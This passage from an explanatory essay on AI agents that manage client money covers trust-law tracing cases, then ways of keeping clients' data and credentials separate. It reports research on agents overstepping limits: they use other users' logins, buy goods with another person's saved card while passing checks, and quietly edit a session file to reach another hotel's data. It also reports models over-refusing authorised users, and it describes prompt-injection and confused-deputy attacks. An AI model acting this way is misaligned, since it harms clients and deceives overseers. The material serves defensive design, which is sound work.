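Woolf left open how to treat an investor who paid in just before the account was frozen, with no withdrawals afterwards, though he thought such an investor would need special consideration. No Barlow Clowes investor was in that position, but Chloe is. Gulfstream, the aircraft maker, lost a case in the US over a similar complaint. It had paid $208,436.89 into a pooled account three days before the company running the account filed for bankruptcy. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2005) upheld proportional sharing, reasoning that the lowest intermediate balance test is much less useful when the money of many similar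 clients is mixed together.

Later clients are safer if the pool was empty before they joined. If the thief had taken all 300, Ana and Ben would have nothing left to trace, and Chloe could claim the whole of her later 100. Woolf confirmed that earlier investors cannot claim money paid in after an account has been emptied.

### Lehman Brothers and clients outside the pool

Financial regulations can replace these rules with their own scheme. The most important test of such a scheme came after Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the American bank's main European trading company, failed on 15 September 2008.

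According to Orrick's *The Lehman Client Money Litigation* (2014), the company had about $2.16 billion in segregated client accounts, several billion less than its clients later claimed. It had never segregated some large sums because it had not recognised them as client money. It had also deposited at least $1 billion of segregated money with a sister bank that failed as well.

The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012) interpreted CASS 7, the British client-money rules for investment firms. Lehman used a permitted method that put client money into the firm's own accounts first. Each business day the firm calculated what it owed clients and moved that amount into client accounts. The judges had to decide whether money Lehman had received but not yet moved belonged to the clients.

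All five judges held that the trust begins when the firm receives the money. Otherwise, the money would stop being the client's on arrival and become the client's again a day later, and the client would be unprotected if the firm failed in between. An operator under CASS 7 therefore can't argue that Ana's 100 belonged to the operator until its software sorted the day's receipts.

The judges split three to two on the remaining issues. The majority held that client money still identifiable in the firm's own "house" accounts joins the pool. It also held that clients share in the pool according to what the firm should have been holding for them, even if the firm never segregated their money.

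Suppose the operator put Ana's 100 and Ben's 200 into a client account but left Chloe's 100 in its own account, where only 60 of it can still be traced. The majority's approach makes a pool of 360 against claims of 400, so everyone receives 90%:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Payment from the pool | 90 | 180 | 90 |

Under the narrower reading, Ana and Ben would have been paid in full, while Chloe would have had to trace the 60 herself and claim the rest as an ordinary creditor. Segregated clients could reasonably object that they were paying for a mistake that did not involve their money. The majority answered that clients do not control whether a firm segregates their money, and that the regulations are meant to give all of them a high level of protection. The ruling also spared unsegregated clients a tracing exercise that the UKSC Blog's *Case comment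 in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe in administration* calls "painstaking".

The majority made clear that this result depends on the wording and purpose of CASS 7, not on general trust law. American operators with money-transmission licences can offer less protection. Some state licensing laws declare that customers' money is held on trust, but the US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas (2015) ruled that such laws do not remove the need to trace the money in a federal bankruptcy.

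### Cryptopia's separate trusts

Cryptopia, a New Zealand exchange, let customers trade about 900 cryptocurrencies. In January 2019 hackers stole about NZ$30 million of cryptocurrency, between 9% and 14% of its holdings, and the company went into liquidation that May. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in Liquidation)* (2020), the High Court of New Zealand had to decide whether the remaining coins, worth about NZ$170 million, belonged to more than 800,000 account holders or to the company, whose creditors and shareholders would share them.

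Cryptopia resembled the pools in earlier sections. Only the company had the keys to the wallets, and it mixed customers' coins of each type with its own. When two customers traded, it changed their balances in its internal ledger but moved no coins on the blockchain.

The judge ruled for the account holders, holding that cryptocurrency is property and that Cryptopia held each type of coin on a separate trust for the customers who owned that type, as Chambers' *Court rules on status of cryptocurrencies* explains. Neither the pooling of coins nor the company's sparse early paperwork prevented a trust. Customers of Celsius, by contrast, had agreed to terms that gave the company title to their coins.

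Separate trusts for each coin also determine who bears the loss from a theft. If Ana owns bitcoin, Ben owns ether and a hacker takes half of the ether, the loss falls on Ben and the other owners of ether. Any stolen coins that the liquidators recover go proportionally to the owners of that coin, according to WTLR's *Ruscoe & anr v Cryptopia Ltd* (2021). Single-coin trusts are easy to administer and limit each loss to the owners of the stolen coin. But customers rarely know how well an exchange protects each coin's wallet, so whether a client shares in a loss may depend largely on luck.

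### Prime Trust's untraceable assets

Prime Trust, a Nevada company, held cash and cryptocurrency for the customers of about 140 other businesses. At its peak it had more than $3.8 billion and processed over 300,000 transactions a day. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for an old wallet. In December 2021 employees discovered that the company could no longer open that wallet. Prime Trust used other customers' money to buy replacement ether, and filed for bankruptcy in August 2023.

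In *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware held on 18 July 2025 that the cash and cryptocurrency in dispute belonged to the company's bankruptcy estate. Judge Kate Stickles found no trust. The contracts let Prime Trust invest or pledge customers' cash for its own benefit, and its standard agreement with businesses disclaimed any fiduciary relationship.

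She added that a trust would not have helped the customers, because nobody could trace their assets. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, the same court, had ruled similarly in 2010 against investors in a Catholic diocese's pooled account. The investors proved that a trust existed but could not trace their money under the lowest intermediate balance test, so the bankruptcy estate took the whole account.

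The evidence about Prime Trust's records came mainly from James Brennan, a forensic accountant. The company paid its own expenses from accounts that held customers' money. It moved round sums between banks without recording which customers' transactions they covered. Its software swept deposits from customers' individual addresses into shared wallets at irregular intervals, and nobody regularly compared those wallets with the ledger. Someone had also manipulated the ledger, so Brennan could not rely on it.

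David Birnbaum of Coinbits, a business that used Prime Trust, replied that every bitcoin transaction is public and anyone can trace the coins back one transaction at a time. Stickles preferred Brennan's evidence because Birnbaum had not examined Prime Trust's records and no objecting customer had traced a deposit.

Both witnesses were partly right. If a wallet combines one bitcoin from Ana with two from Ben and then sends out half of the total, the blockchain shows the deposits and the payment, but no inspection can reveal whose coins left, so a court needs a rule to decide. To apply the rolling charge, the court would need only the amounts and times of deposits and withdrawals, which the blockchain records, and a reliable list of which customer each transaction belonged to. Prime Trust's ledger should have supplied that list.

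Another criticism, published in Bitcoin Magazine, is that different cryptocurrencies cannot physically mix because they exist on different blockchains. This is correct, and it is why Cryptopia's coins could be divided into separate trusts. But it would not have been enough for Prime Trust's customers, because the judge found no trust and the company had still mixed each customer's coins with its own and other customers' coins of the same type.

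The customers therefore had to share with the other unsecured creditors. The court approved payment in dollars, with each claim valued at prices from the day of the bankruptcy filing, although Bitcoin's price had roughly quadrupled by the time of the ruling. The official winding up the company expected to start paying dollars within six months, whereas returning coins would have taken another year and a half. *Prime Core Ch. 11 Admin Says It Cashed Out Crypto For $35M* (Archer, 2025) reports that he had raised about $35 million from selling the cryptocurrency by October 2025.

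The ruling left out the payments company Strike. In March 2026, a trust created to pursue claims for Prime Trust's creditors sued Strike to recover at least $13.9 million and 1,758 bitcoin that the company received before the bankruptcy. Strike's defence relies on Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted for assets held through brokers and other intermediaries.

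Under Article 8, a client and an intermediary can agree to treat almost any property as a "financial asset" in a securities account. The intermediary then does not own the portion of its holdings in that asset needed to satisfy its clients' claims. Blockchain Association, SIFMA and FIA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026) argues, in support of Strike, that this protection does not depend on keeping each client's assets separate. The three trade associations have a strong interest in the outcome because they represent firms that rely on such agreements. The 2025 ruling did not address Article 8, and the court had not scheduled a hearing on Strike's defence when the associations filed their motion in July.

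Article 8 also specifies how clients share. Maine's version, in the *Maine Revised Statutes*, gives each client a proportional interest in the particular asset, "without regard to the time" the client acquired it. Chloe would receive 62.5 under this rule, even if the records clearly showed that the theft came first. An American operator that qualifies as an intermediary should probably still include an Article 8 clause, since sharing a shortfall with other clients is usually better than sharing everything with the operator's lenders.

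### What the agent's log would need to show

The rolling charge is easy to calculate if the operator records events in the right order:

| Event | Pool | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays in 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben pays in 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| A thief takes 150 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Chloe pays in 100 | 250 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing the loss gets harder if clients keep using the pool before anyone discovers the theft. Suppose the ledger still credits Ben with 200, and the agent pays his bill of 150. His real share was only 100, so the other 50 came from Ana and Chloe. Charging that 50 to them in proportion to their shares leaves Ana with 33.3 and Chloe with 66.7. Proportional sharing of the remaining 100 would give Ana 40, Ben 20 and Chloe 40, on top of the 150 Ben has already had. A court can see who has received too much only if a log records every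 such payment.

To make the rolling charge workable, the log would need these details:

- **Deposits and withdrawals:** the client, amount, time and bank or blockchain reference of each one, with the balance before and after it.
- **Authority:** the instruction behind each payment and the client whose bill or purchase it covered, so that an authorised payment is charged to that client alone.
- **Internal transfers:** both ends of every movement between accounts or wallets, and the clients' shares that moved with it.
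- **The operator's own money:** each sum it paid in or took out, and whether it meant a deposit to replace missing client money. *Hallett* and *Roscoe* make these entries important.
- **Purchases:** any asset bought from the pool, which clients may be able to claim under *Oatway*.
- **Corrections:** when the original event happened, as well as when someone discovered the mistake.

The log needs to be protected from the agent in the same way as the ledger. If the agent can edit the log, a court has little reason to trust it more than Prime Trust's records.

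With such a log, the old objection about arithmetic largely disappears. An investment fund already does an equivalent calculation when it sells units. Ana and Ben begin with 300 units worth 1 each. The theft cuts the value of a unit to 0.5, so Chloe's 100 buys 200 units. The 500 units are then worth 250 in total, and Ana, Ben and Chloe receive 50, 100 and 100. After a loss, the program has to change only the unit price, however many clients there are. A modern computer could easily handle even Prime Trust's 300,000 daily transactions.

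Finding out when the money went missing is harder. The calculation needs a date for each loss, and a thief or a malfunctioning agent may have bypassed the log. The investigation into Synapse never established the source of its shortfall. Without dates, the rolling charge can't work, and proportional sharing is the sensible alternative.

Daily reconciliation narrows this uncertainty. If the bank balance matched the records at midnight on Monday and was 150 short at midnight on Tuesday, the loss happened on Tuesday. A court could divide it among everyone in the pool that day and exclude Chloe if she joined on Wednesday. This is less exact than dividing it among those in the pool at the moment of the theft, but much cheaper than reconstructing months of payments.

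Legal costs are another argument against the rolling charge. In the example, using it instead of proportional sharing gives Chloe 37.5 more, 12.5 of it from Ana and 25 from Ben. If a dispute over the log costs the pool 40 in legal and accounting fees, the clients together lose more than Chloe gains. Woolf considered such costs relevant when he compared the methods, and they arise even if the computing is free.

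Good logs therefore make the rolling charge a realistic option for an operator whose clients rely on general trust law. An operator could reduce disputes by naming the method in its terms, because English judges give weight to what clients intended. Where CASS 7 or Article 8 applies, the regulations require proportional sharing, so even a perfect log would only help establish how much is left and what each client can claim.

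## Keeping each client's data and credentials separate

The operator has to prevent leaks of clients' data because a court cannot undo them, whereas it can divide missing money among the clients. The logins to the clients' own bank accounts need similar care.

### How an agent mixes clients up

A language model works from its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the operator's instructions, the conversation, documents and results from outside services. If one session handles requests from two clients, Ana and Ben, the model receives everything as a single stretch of text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual format for chat models has only one "user" role. Developers who serve several people put everyone's messages under that role and add the names as ordinary text.

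Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed how an attacker can exploit a context that mixes input from different users. Their test agent ran a smart home for an owner and guests. They combined the owner's request to read out guests' messages with a guest's instruction to ignore everything else and open the front door. The attack remained practical even against a model trained to resist such instructions.

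Mixing can also happen between sessions. A model retains nothing between sessions by itself, so the operator stores notes from earlier work and searches them when a new task arrives. The search usually ranks notes by how closely their meaning matches the task. If all clients' notes are in one store, Ana's request to pay an electricity bill will also match Ben's notes about his. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment, MemLeak, in which a search of a shared store returned other users' entries.

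An operator may also give its agent one login that covers many clients' accounts with a service. The service then cannot identify which client the agent is working for.

Ordinary software underneath the agent can also mix up clients. For nine hours in 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's names, billing addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. ChatGPT's own code was correct. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) traces the leak to a software library that reused connections to a data store. When a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next user.

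In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in a connection it had built for AI agents. The bug could have shown one customer's data to another. It affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the connection offline for almost two weeks.

### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it did not distinguish between its own permissions and the user's.

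Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses authority given by one person on behalf of another, by mistake or through manipulation. Ji and colleagues give a more recent example, in which a phone app without permission to read the user's location gets the location through the phone's settings app. An agent that pays Ben's bill with Chloe's login is a confused deputy whether a fake invoice tricked it or it picked the wrong note from memory.

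The traditional remedy is to make the program check whose authority it is using. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) argues that this remedy fails for language models. A model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may follow text in an invoice instead of the operator's rules. It can also respond differently to the same input, so testing can estimate how often it chooses the wrong client but cannot show that it never will.

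### Privacy and usefulness in Muses-Bench

In April 2026, Yang, Zhu and colleagues published Muses-Bench, a test of how models serve several users, and they have since extended it to 26 models. In one part, the model controls access to a resource such as a company's salary records. An HR director is allowed to see the records but an engineer is not, and both question the same model. In some versions, the unauthorised user falsely claims to have permission, presses for an answer or uses role-play. Another model simulates the users for up to ten rounds.

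The privacy score measures how well the model keeps protected information from unauthorised users. The usefulness score ("utility" in the benchmark) measures how well it serves authorised users. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

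The two GPT models kept almost everything secret, partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault and disclosed too much. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China, did well on both measures, so a model can protect privacy without losing this much usefulness. But even a score of 98.1 is too low for an operator with thousands of clients to rely on. Most of the test conversations included an attack, so leaks should be rarer among ordinary clients.

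Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. The much older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and then levelled off. An operator that tests its agent only with single questions would miss most of these leaks.

Another part of the benchmark tests conflicting instructions. Users have different ranks, and the model must follow the highest-ranking user when they disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the instructions were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. These figures apply only loosely to Ana, Ben and Chloe, because they have no ranking.

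Yang, Zhu and colleagues had four models arrange meetings among several people, then repeated the task with one organiser answering from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points under the same constraints, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people rather than from the scheduling.

A rerun of the privacy test left the attacker alone with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less in this version, but GPT-5.2 went from leaking nothing when authorised users were also present to leaking in 32% of conversations. In both versions, the protected information was in the model's context. Giving each client a private conversation is therefore not enough if the agent can still see other clients' data.

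Muses-Bench uses invented companies and users, and these single-user comparisons covered only four models, none of them among the newest. The scores show that models make such mistakes under pressure, but not how often a real money app would leak data.

### Contamination without an attacker

An agent can harm one client by applying another client's preferences, even if it reveals nothing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *No Attacker Needed*, using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent answered questions about hospital databases and kept its past solutions in a memory shared by all users. Another helped people in a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's earlier conversations.

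The researchers wrote 34 harmless preferences that one user might express, such as reading "last year" as the past 12 months or rounding costs to whole numbers. They then gave the agent another user's task, which it could do correctly without the preference, and compared runs with and without the preference in shared memory. The preference changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data.

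In one Slack example, a user agreed with the agent that the "general" channel was only for official announcements. Someone else later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was "general". The agent posted it in "random" instead, where half as many people would see it.

A money agent could easily do the same. Suppose Ben asks it to ignore payments under 5 when totalling his spending. If it then also leaves such payments out of Ana's total, she plans her budget around a wrong figure. Nobody has learned a secret or tampered with anything, so a search for suspicious activity would find nothing. In one of the two hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and the rest produced no answer.

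Yang, Li and colleagues tried rewriting each note before storing it, to keep the useful facts and remove personal preferences. In the Slack test, this reduced contamination from 57% to 6%. In the hospital tests, contamination fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the shared memory also contained computer code from earlier tasks. The rewriting removed the sentence about rounding, but the code still rounded the numbers.

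GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at noticing that a preference belongs to someone else. The researchers also chose preferences and tasks that were likely to clash, so the rates are much higher than an operator should expect in normal use. But an operator that reuses one client's successful solutions for other clients could unknowingly spread that client's preferences.

### When an agent finds another client's login

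So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, examined what happens when the shared memory contains passwords. They worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change. In their October 2026 study, they separated three events: another user's login reaches the model, the model uses it, and the other user's account changes. In this environment, the chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

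P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

Researchers put 763 past logins from all the users into one store and retrieved the five most relevant notes for each task. Those notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, this exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. It disappeared only when each user had a separate store.

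The models rarely used the logins they found for other users. When the notes were written as accounts of past sessions, DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs. When the notes presented each login as a fact about the current user, DeepSeek Flash did so in three of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. These results are reassuring, but they depended on which notes the search returned.

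So and colleagues then ran a stress test in which they replaced the user's login for one app with a single login that belonged to someone else but was presented as the user's record. Seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs, and the other user's account changed in up to 43%. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the wrong one, DeepSeek Flash used the wrong one once in 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

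The danger therefore arises when a client's own login is missing, as it would be for a new client or one whose old password the operator has just deleted. If Chloe has not yet connected her bank and the search returns only Ben's login, an unlabelled note could lead the agent into Ben's account.

A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task can miss such mistakes. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check even though it had used another user's access. In one of them, DeepSeek Flash used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and it passed all nine checks.

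### Labels on credentials and earmarking

Naming the owner in the sentence of the memory that contained the login, with everything else kept the same, reduced this misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. The model was not just matching a person's name to a similar username, because naming the owner also reduced misuse when the usernames were phone numbers, from 17 of 35 runs to none for both models tested.

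These results from the stress test show that the way the memory attached the owner's name to the login greatly affected how often the model used the wrong login. Both the wording and the position of the name varied, so position alone may not explain the differences. Each figure is the number of runs out of 35 in which the model used the wrong login.

| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
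|---|---|---|
| No owner named | 31 | 31 |
| No owner named, but an instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Correct owner in a tag at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Correct owner at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
| Correct owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Current user wrongly named as owner at the start of the line | 32 | 30 |

Naming the owner in the sentence slightly reduced the number of tasks the models completed. When the memory contained only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with notes in this form than with no stored logins. The models often looked the passwords up again instead of relying on the notes.

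This labelling resembles the earmarking that trust law requires of trustees. Both make it harder to mistake one person's property for another's. A trustee who keeps Ana's and Ben's share certificates in one drawer needs to have the owner's name on each, just as an agent needs to label Ana's and Ben's passwords.

The comparison with a trustee fails when a label is wrong. If a trustee writes Ben's name on Ana's certificate, Ana still owns the shares and can prove it with other evidence. An agent may have only the label, and will act on it within seconds. So and colleagues found that when the label wrongly named the current user as the owner, the models used the other person's login about as often as they did with no label. They misused it less often when the wrong name was in a full sentence, but still did so in 13 and 19 of 35 runs.

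Correct labels can also help an attacker find the right target. When the prompt included an unverified claim directing the agent to a named person's account, the two models acted in that account in nine and eight of ten runs. Neither model did so in the runs without the claim.

Trust law usually requires an outside record, which reduces the danger of false labels. An operator can apply the same idea by taking the owner's name from the client's login session. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the name into the memory, because a model that misidentifies the client would also write the wrong label. Even a correct label does not stop anyone from using the password. According to So and colleagues, labels should be only a second layer of protection behind access controls.

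### Separate memories and sessions

Some confidentiality and security rules already bind operators. American agency law forbids a legal agent from using or disclosing a client's confidential information for its own or a third party's purposes. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires many non-bank financial companies to restrict access to customer information, and European data-protection law requires security appropriate to the risk. None of these rules specifies how to keep clients' data and credentials separate inside an AI agent, so operators largely decide this themselves.

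The simplest design gives each client a separate memory and lets the agent open only the memory of the client it is serving. The operator could instead keep one shared memory and filter each search by owner, or check who owns the results before the model sees them. Each of these three methods blocked the leak in the MemLeak experiment. But a separate memory contains no other client's data, so its protection doesn't depend on every search applying a filter.

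An access filter can easily be missing from one route into the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service run by a company where several of them work. The service kept customers' data separate. Within one customer's data, however, it applied each agent's permitted scope to searches but not to requests by ID number, so an agent could read notes outside its scope by requesting them directly. The company fixed the gap during the study.

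If such a service treats an operator's whole business as one customer, only this narrower limit separates Ana, Ben and Chloe. The operator therefore needs to test every way of reading the data, including backups and staff tools.

If each client has a separate memory, the agent can't use what it learns with one client to help another. For example, if it works out why a certain bank rejects payments, it has to work this out again for every other client. The operator can keep a shared store of general advice, but a person should approve each entry, because even harmless-looking solutions can contain one client's preferences. Couples with joint accounts also need a way to share data deliberately.

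The operator should separate the sessions too, giving each client a context window, temporary files and credentials that no other client's session can reach. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tested a version of this design on Muses-Bench. A program first looks up what each user may see. A separate copy of the model then answers each user, given only that user's messages and permitted information. Another program checks each answer and replaces it with a refusal if it contains information that the user may not see.

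All four models tested with this system reached a perfect privacy score. DeepSeek's usefulness also rose from 0.60 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the model no longer had to refuse authorised users as a precaution. Separate sessions alone did not prevent every leak, since the models' privacy scores were between 0.93 and 0.998 before the last program's check.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the final program removes exactly what the benchmark measures. The program searches each answer for items on a list of protected words and numbers, and the benchmark counts a leak when an answer contains an item from that list. If the list contained Chloe's balance as "100", an answer that she had "a hundred" could pass both the program and the benchmark. A list works well for account numbers and passwords, but poorly for facts that people can express in many ways, such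 as an illness or a plan to divorce.

Relying on the model to decide who may receive which information is not safe. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured accidental leaks between users through answers, shared memory and messages between agents. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even leading models could not reliably decide which information was appropriate or who was allowed to receive it.

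Isolation can also make an agent less capable. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, a system that gives each tool its own isolated model. It completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions on work that needed several tools. Their own system, which checks each action against fixed rules outside the model, completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Separating clients should limit an agent less than separating tools, because an agent that pays Ana's bills may well need both her email and her bank account but has no reason to need Ben's.

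### Removing the client's name from the tools

An agent reads data by calling tools, which are small programs with fields for the agent to fill in. A typical tool for reading transactions would have one field for the client and another for the dates. The server checks that the agent may see that client's data before returning it.

If the agent's credential covers all three clients, the check passes for all of them. A hidden instruction in Ben's invoice could make the agent fill in Chloe's name, and the server would correctly confirm that the agent has access to her data. Baig and colleagues propose removing the client field, so that the agent can specify only the dates and the server gets the client's identity from a credential the agent cannot change.

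The researchers tested this idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations, using data from a hotel-management company. The agent worked for a user who was entitled to see data from three hotels but was working on only one. In the most realistic trials, the user asked for the same figures from another hotel, supposedly to compare the properties. They counted any data from that other hotel as a leak.

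| Design of the tool | Trials with this request | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fills in the hotel | 41 | 26 |
| Agent fills in the hotel, with an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 33 | 0 |
| No field for the hotel | 56 | 12 |

With the hotel field present, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server allowed every attempt. The three versions of GPT-5.6 declined all 15 of their requests, while Claude Opus 5 complied with all 18. Some of these results reversed under more obvious attacks, in which messages posed as commands from a higher authority or hid instructions in a guest's record. Under those attacks, Claude leaked nothing in 26 trials with the hotel field, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 27 of 36. Switching models could therefore change an operator's risk considerably, even if its own code stays the same.

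The instruction not to retrieve other hotels' data worked in all 33 trials, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The instruction might also fail with a different model or a more persuasive request, but neither would let the agent use a missing field.

When the tool had no hotel field, no agent got another hotel's data through the tool itself. The 12 leaks happened because the test system stored the current hotel's identity in a file that the agent could edit. Seven agents changed that file and five wrote a new one, and none told the user. Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4 mini. Agents running on Claude could have done the same, but none did.

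The operator can close this route by putting the client's identity in a digitally signed token, which the agent cannot forge without the signing key. The company's live server uses such tokens and rejected every altered or unsigned one the researchers sent. It is also sensible not to give an agent general access to files and commands if it only needs to pay bills.

Some agents used a session file from another trial, so the log attributed their actions to the wrong session. An operator has the same problem if an agent uses Chloe's credential to make a payment for Ben. If the log records only the credential, Chloe would appear to have requested the payment. The log should also record which client's session started the request.

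Removing the field protects clients only if the credential is narrow enough. On the hotel company's live server, the credential covers every hotel the user may see, so a mistake within that group is still possible. An operator that gave its agent one credential for all its clients would gain almost nothing from removing the field. The operator needs to issue a new credential for each session, covering only that session's client.

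Baig and colleagues also found that a correct filter on one table does not protect the tables connected to it. The hotels shared a register of guests, and 15.72% of the records in one link between tables crossed from one hotel to another. A query limited to one hotel's bookings could therefore return guest details that belonged to another. Their system adds the filter to every connected table.

The protection slowed the system. With access to three hotels, a typical database query took 452 milliseconds instead of 65, mostly because the database lacked a suitable index. With 15 or more hotels, it took about ten seconds. Enforcing the limits inside the database was safer and faster, at about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels, but the company had not yet approved the change for its main system.

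To avoid a leak like ChatGPT's in 2023, the company also opened a new database connection for every request, which added 638 milliseconds, partly because the researchers were connecting remotely. These delays matter little for an agent that pays monthly bills, but could be unacceptable for one that trades shares. All the measurements come from one system, and the researchers work for the company that runs it.

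### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

Even if an operator keeps its clients perfectly separate inside the agent, one thief can take all their tokens if the operator stores them together. This happened in August 2025 to Salesloft, an American sales-software company that owned an AI chat agent called Drift. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many also gave it tokens for their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records.

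Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took its clients' tokens. From 8 August they used these tokens to copy data from the clients' Salesforce accounts, one after another, and searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Zscaler. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

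The attackers had valid tokens, and most of the accounts accepted them from anywhere. Each token belonged to one business and gave access to that business's data, and the agent had not confused its clients, so labels and separate memories would not have helped.

The identity-management company Okta had limited its account to approved internet addresses, and the attempt to use its token failed. An operator can ask banks and other services to apply the same restriction, so that a stolen token is useless outside the operator's systems. It can also request tokens that expire within minutes and keep the means of renewing them in a separate system that releases tokens for one client at a time. A thief who broke into the agent while it was serving Ana might then get her token, but not Ben's or Chloe's.

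## Conflicts between the operator and its clients

An operator can keep every client's money, data and credentials separate and still use its position for its own benefit. If Ana asks the agent to invest her 100, the agent could choose a fund that pays the operator a commission of 2. If the operator is her fiduciary, it owes her the 2 unless she gave informed consent to the commission, even if the ledger is accurate and she is happy with the fund.

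### No conflict and no profit

The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from acting where its own interests may conflict with its duty to the client, and the no-profit rule bars it from profiting from its position. Neither rule applies if the client gives informed consent.

Courts trace these rules to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The judge, Lord King, made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have had the lease. He feared that if trustees could take a lease themselves after a refusal, they would rarely renew one for the people they served.

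In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor advised a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. He and a member of the family used what they had learned while representing the trust to buy most of the other shares with their own money. They reorganised the company, and both they and the trust made large gains. The House of Lords accepted that they had acted honestly but ruled, three to two, that they had to give up their profits, less a generous payment for their work. The dissenting judges saw no real conflict, because the trust had not been going to buy those shares.

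American agency law divides the same ideas into narrower duties. These are the relevant sections of the American Law Institute's summary, with examples of how an operator might breach them:

| Section | Duty of a legal agent | Possible breach by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the client's benefit | Delaying Ben's payments to earn interest on his money |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through its position | Keeping a secret commission on Ana's fund |
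| 8.03 | Do not deal with the client as the other party, or for the other party | Selling Ana the operator's own investments |
| 8.04 | Do not compete with the client or help its competitors | Bidding against Ben for a property he asked the agent to buy |
| 8.05 | Do not use the client's property or confidential information for other purposes | Using Chloe's bank records to design a product |

Lawyers call handing over a profit disgorgement. It does not depend on a loss, partly because a loss is hard to prove. To prove one, Ana would have to show which fund the agent would have chosen if none had paid a commission. If the agent is a language model, even the operator may not know that, but the commission of 2 is in the operator's accounts. Disgorgement also removes the reason to take the commission. If the operator only had to compensate clients who could prove a loss, it would keep the commissions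 on its other clients' investments.

English judges have kept the strict rule even though it can take money from an honest fiduciary who helped the client, as it did in *Boardman*. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that fiduciaries must give up a profit even if they can show that they would have made it without breaching their duty. The same court held in *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014) that an agent holds a secret commission on trust for its client. If the operator goes bankrupt, Ana can therefore claim the 2 ahead of its ordinary creditors, provided she can still trace it.

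A client's consent counts only if the fiduciary acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the client's decision. A terms-of-service clause stating that the operator "may receive payments from partners" would probably be too vague. The operator would be much safer if it told Ana, before the purchase, that this fund pays it 2 and that similar funds pay it nothing.

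### How operators earn money

These rules bind an operator only in activities where it is a fiduciary. Under the test in *Hopcraft*, it is more likely to be one when it manages clients' money than when it openly sells them something. Where it is a fiduciary, it needs the client's consent for several ordinary sources of income.

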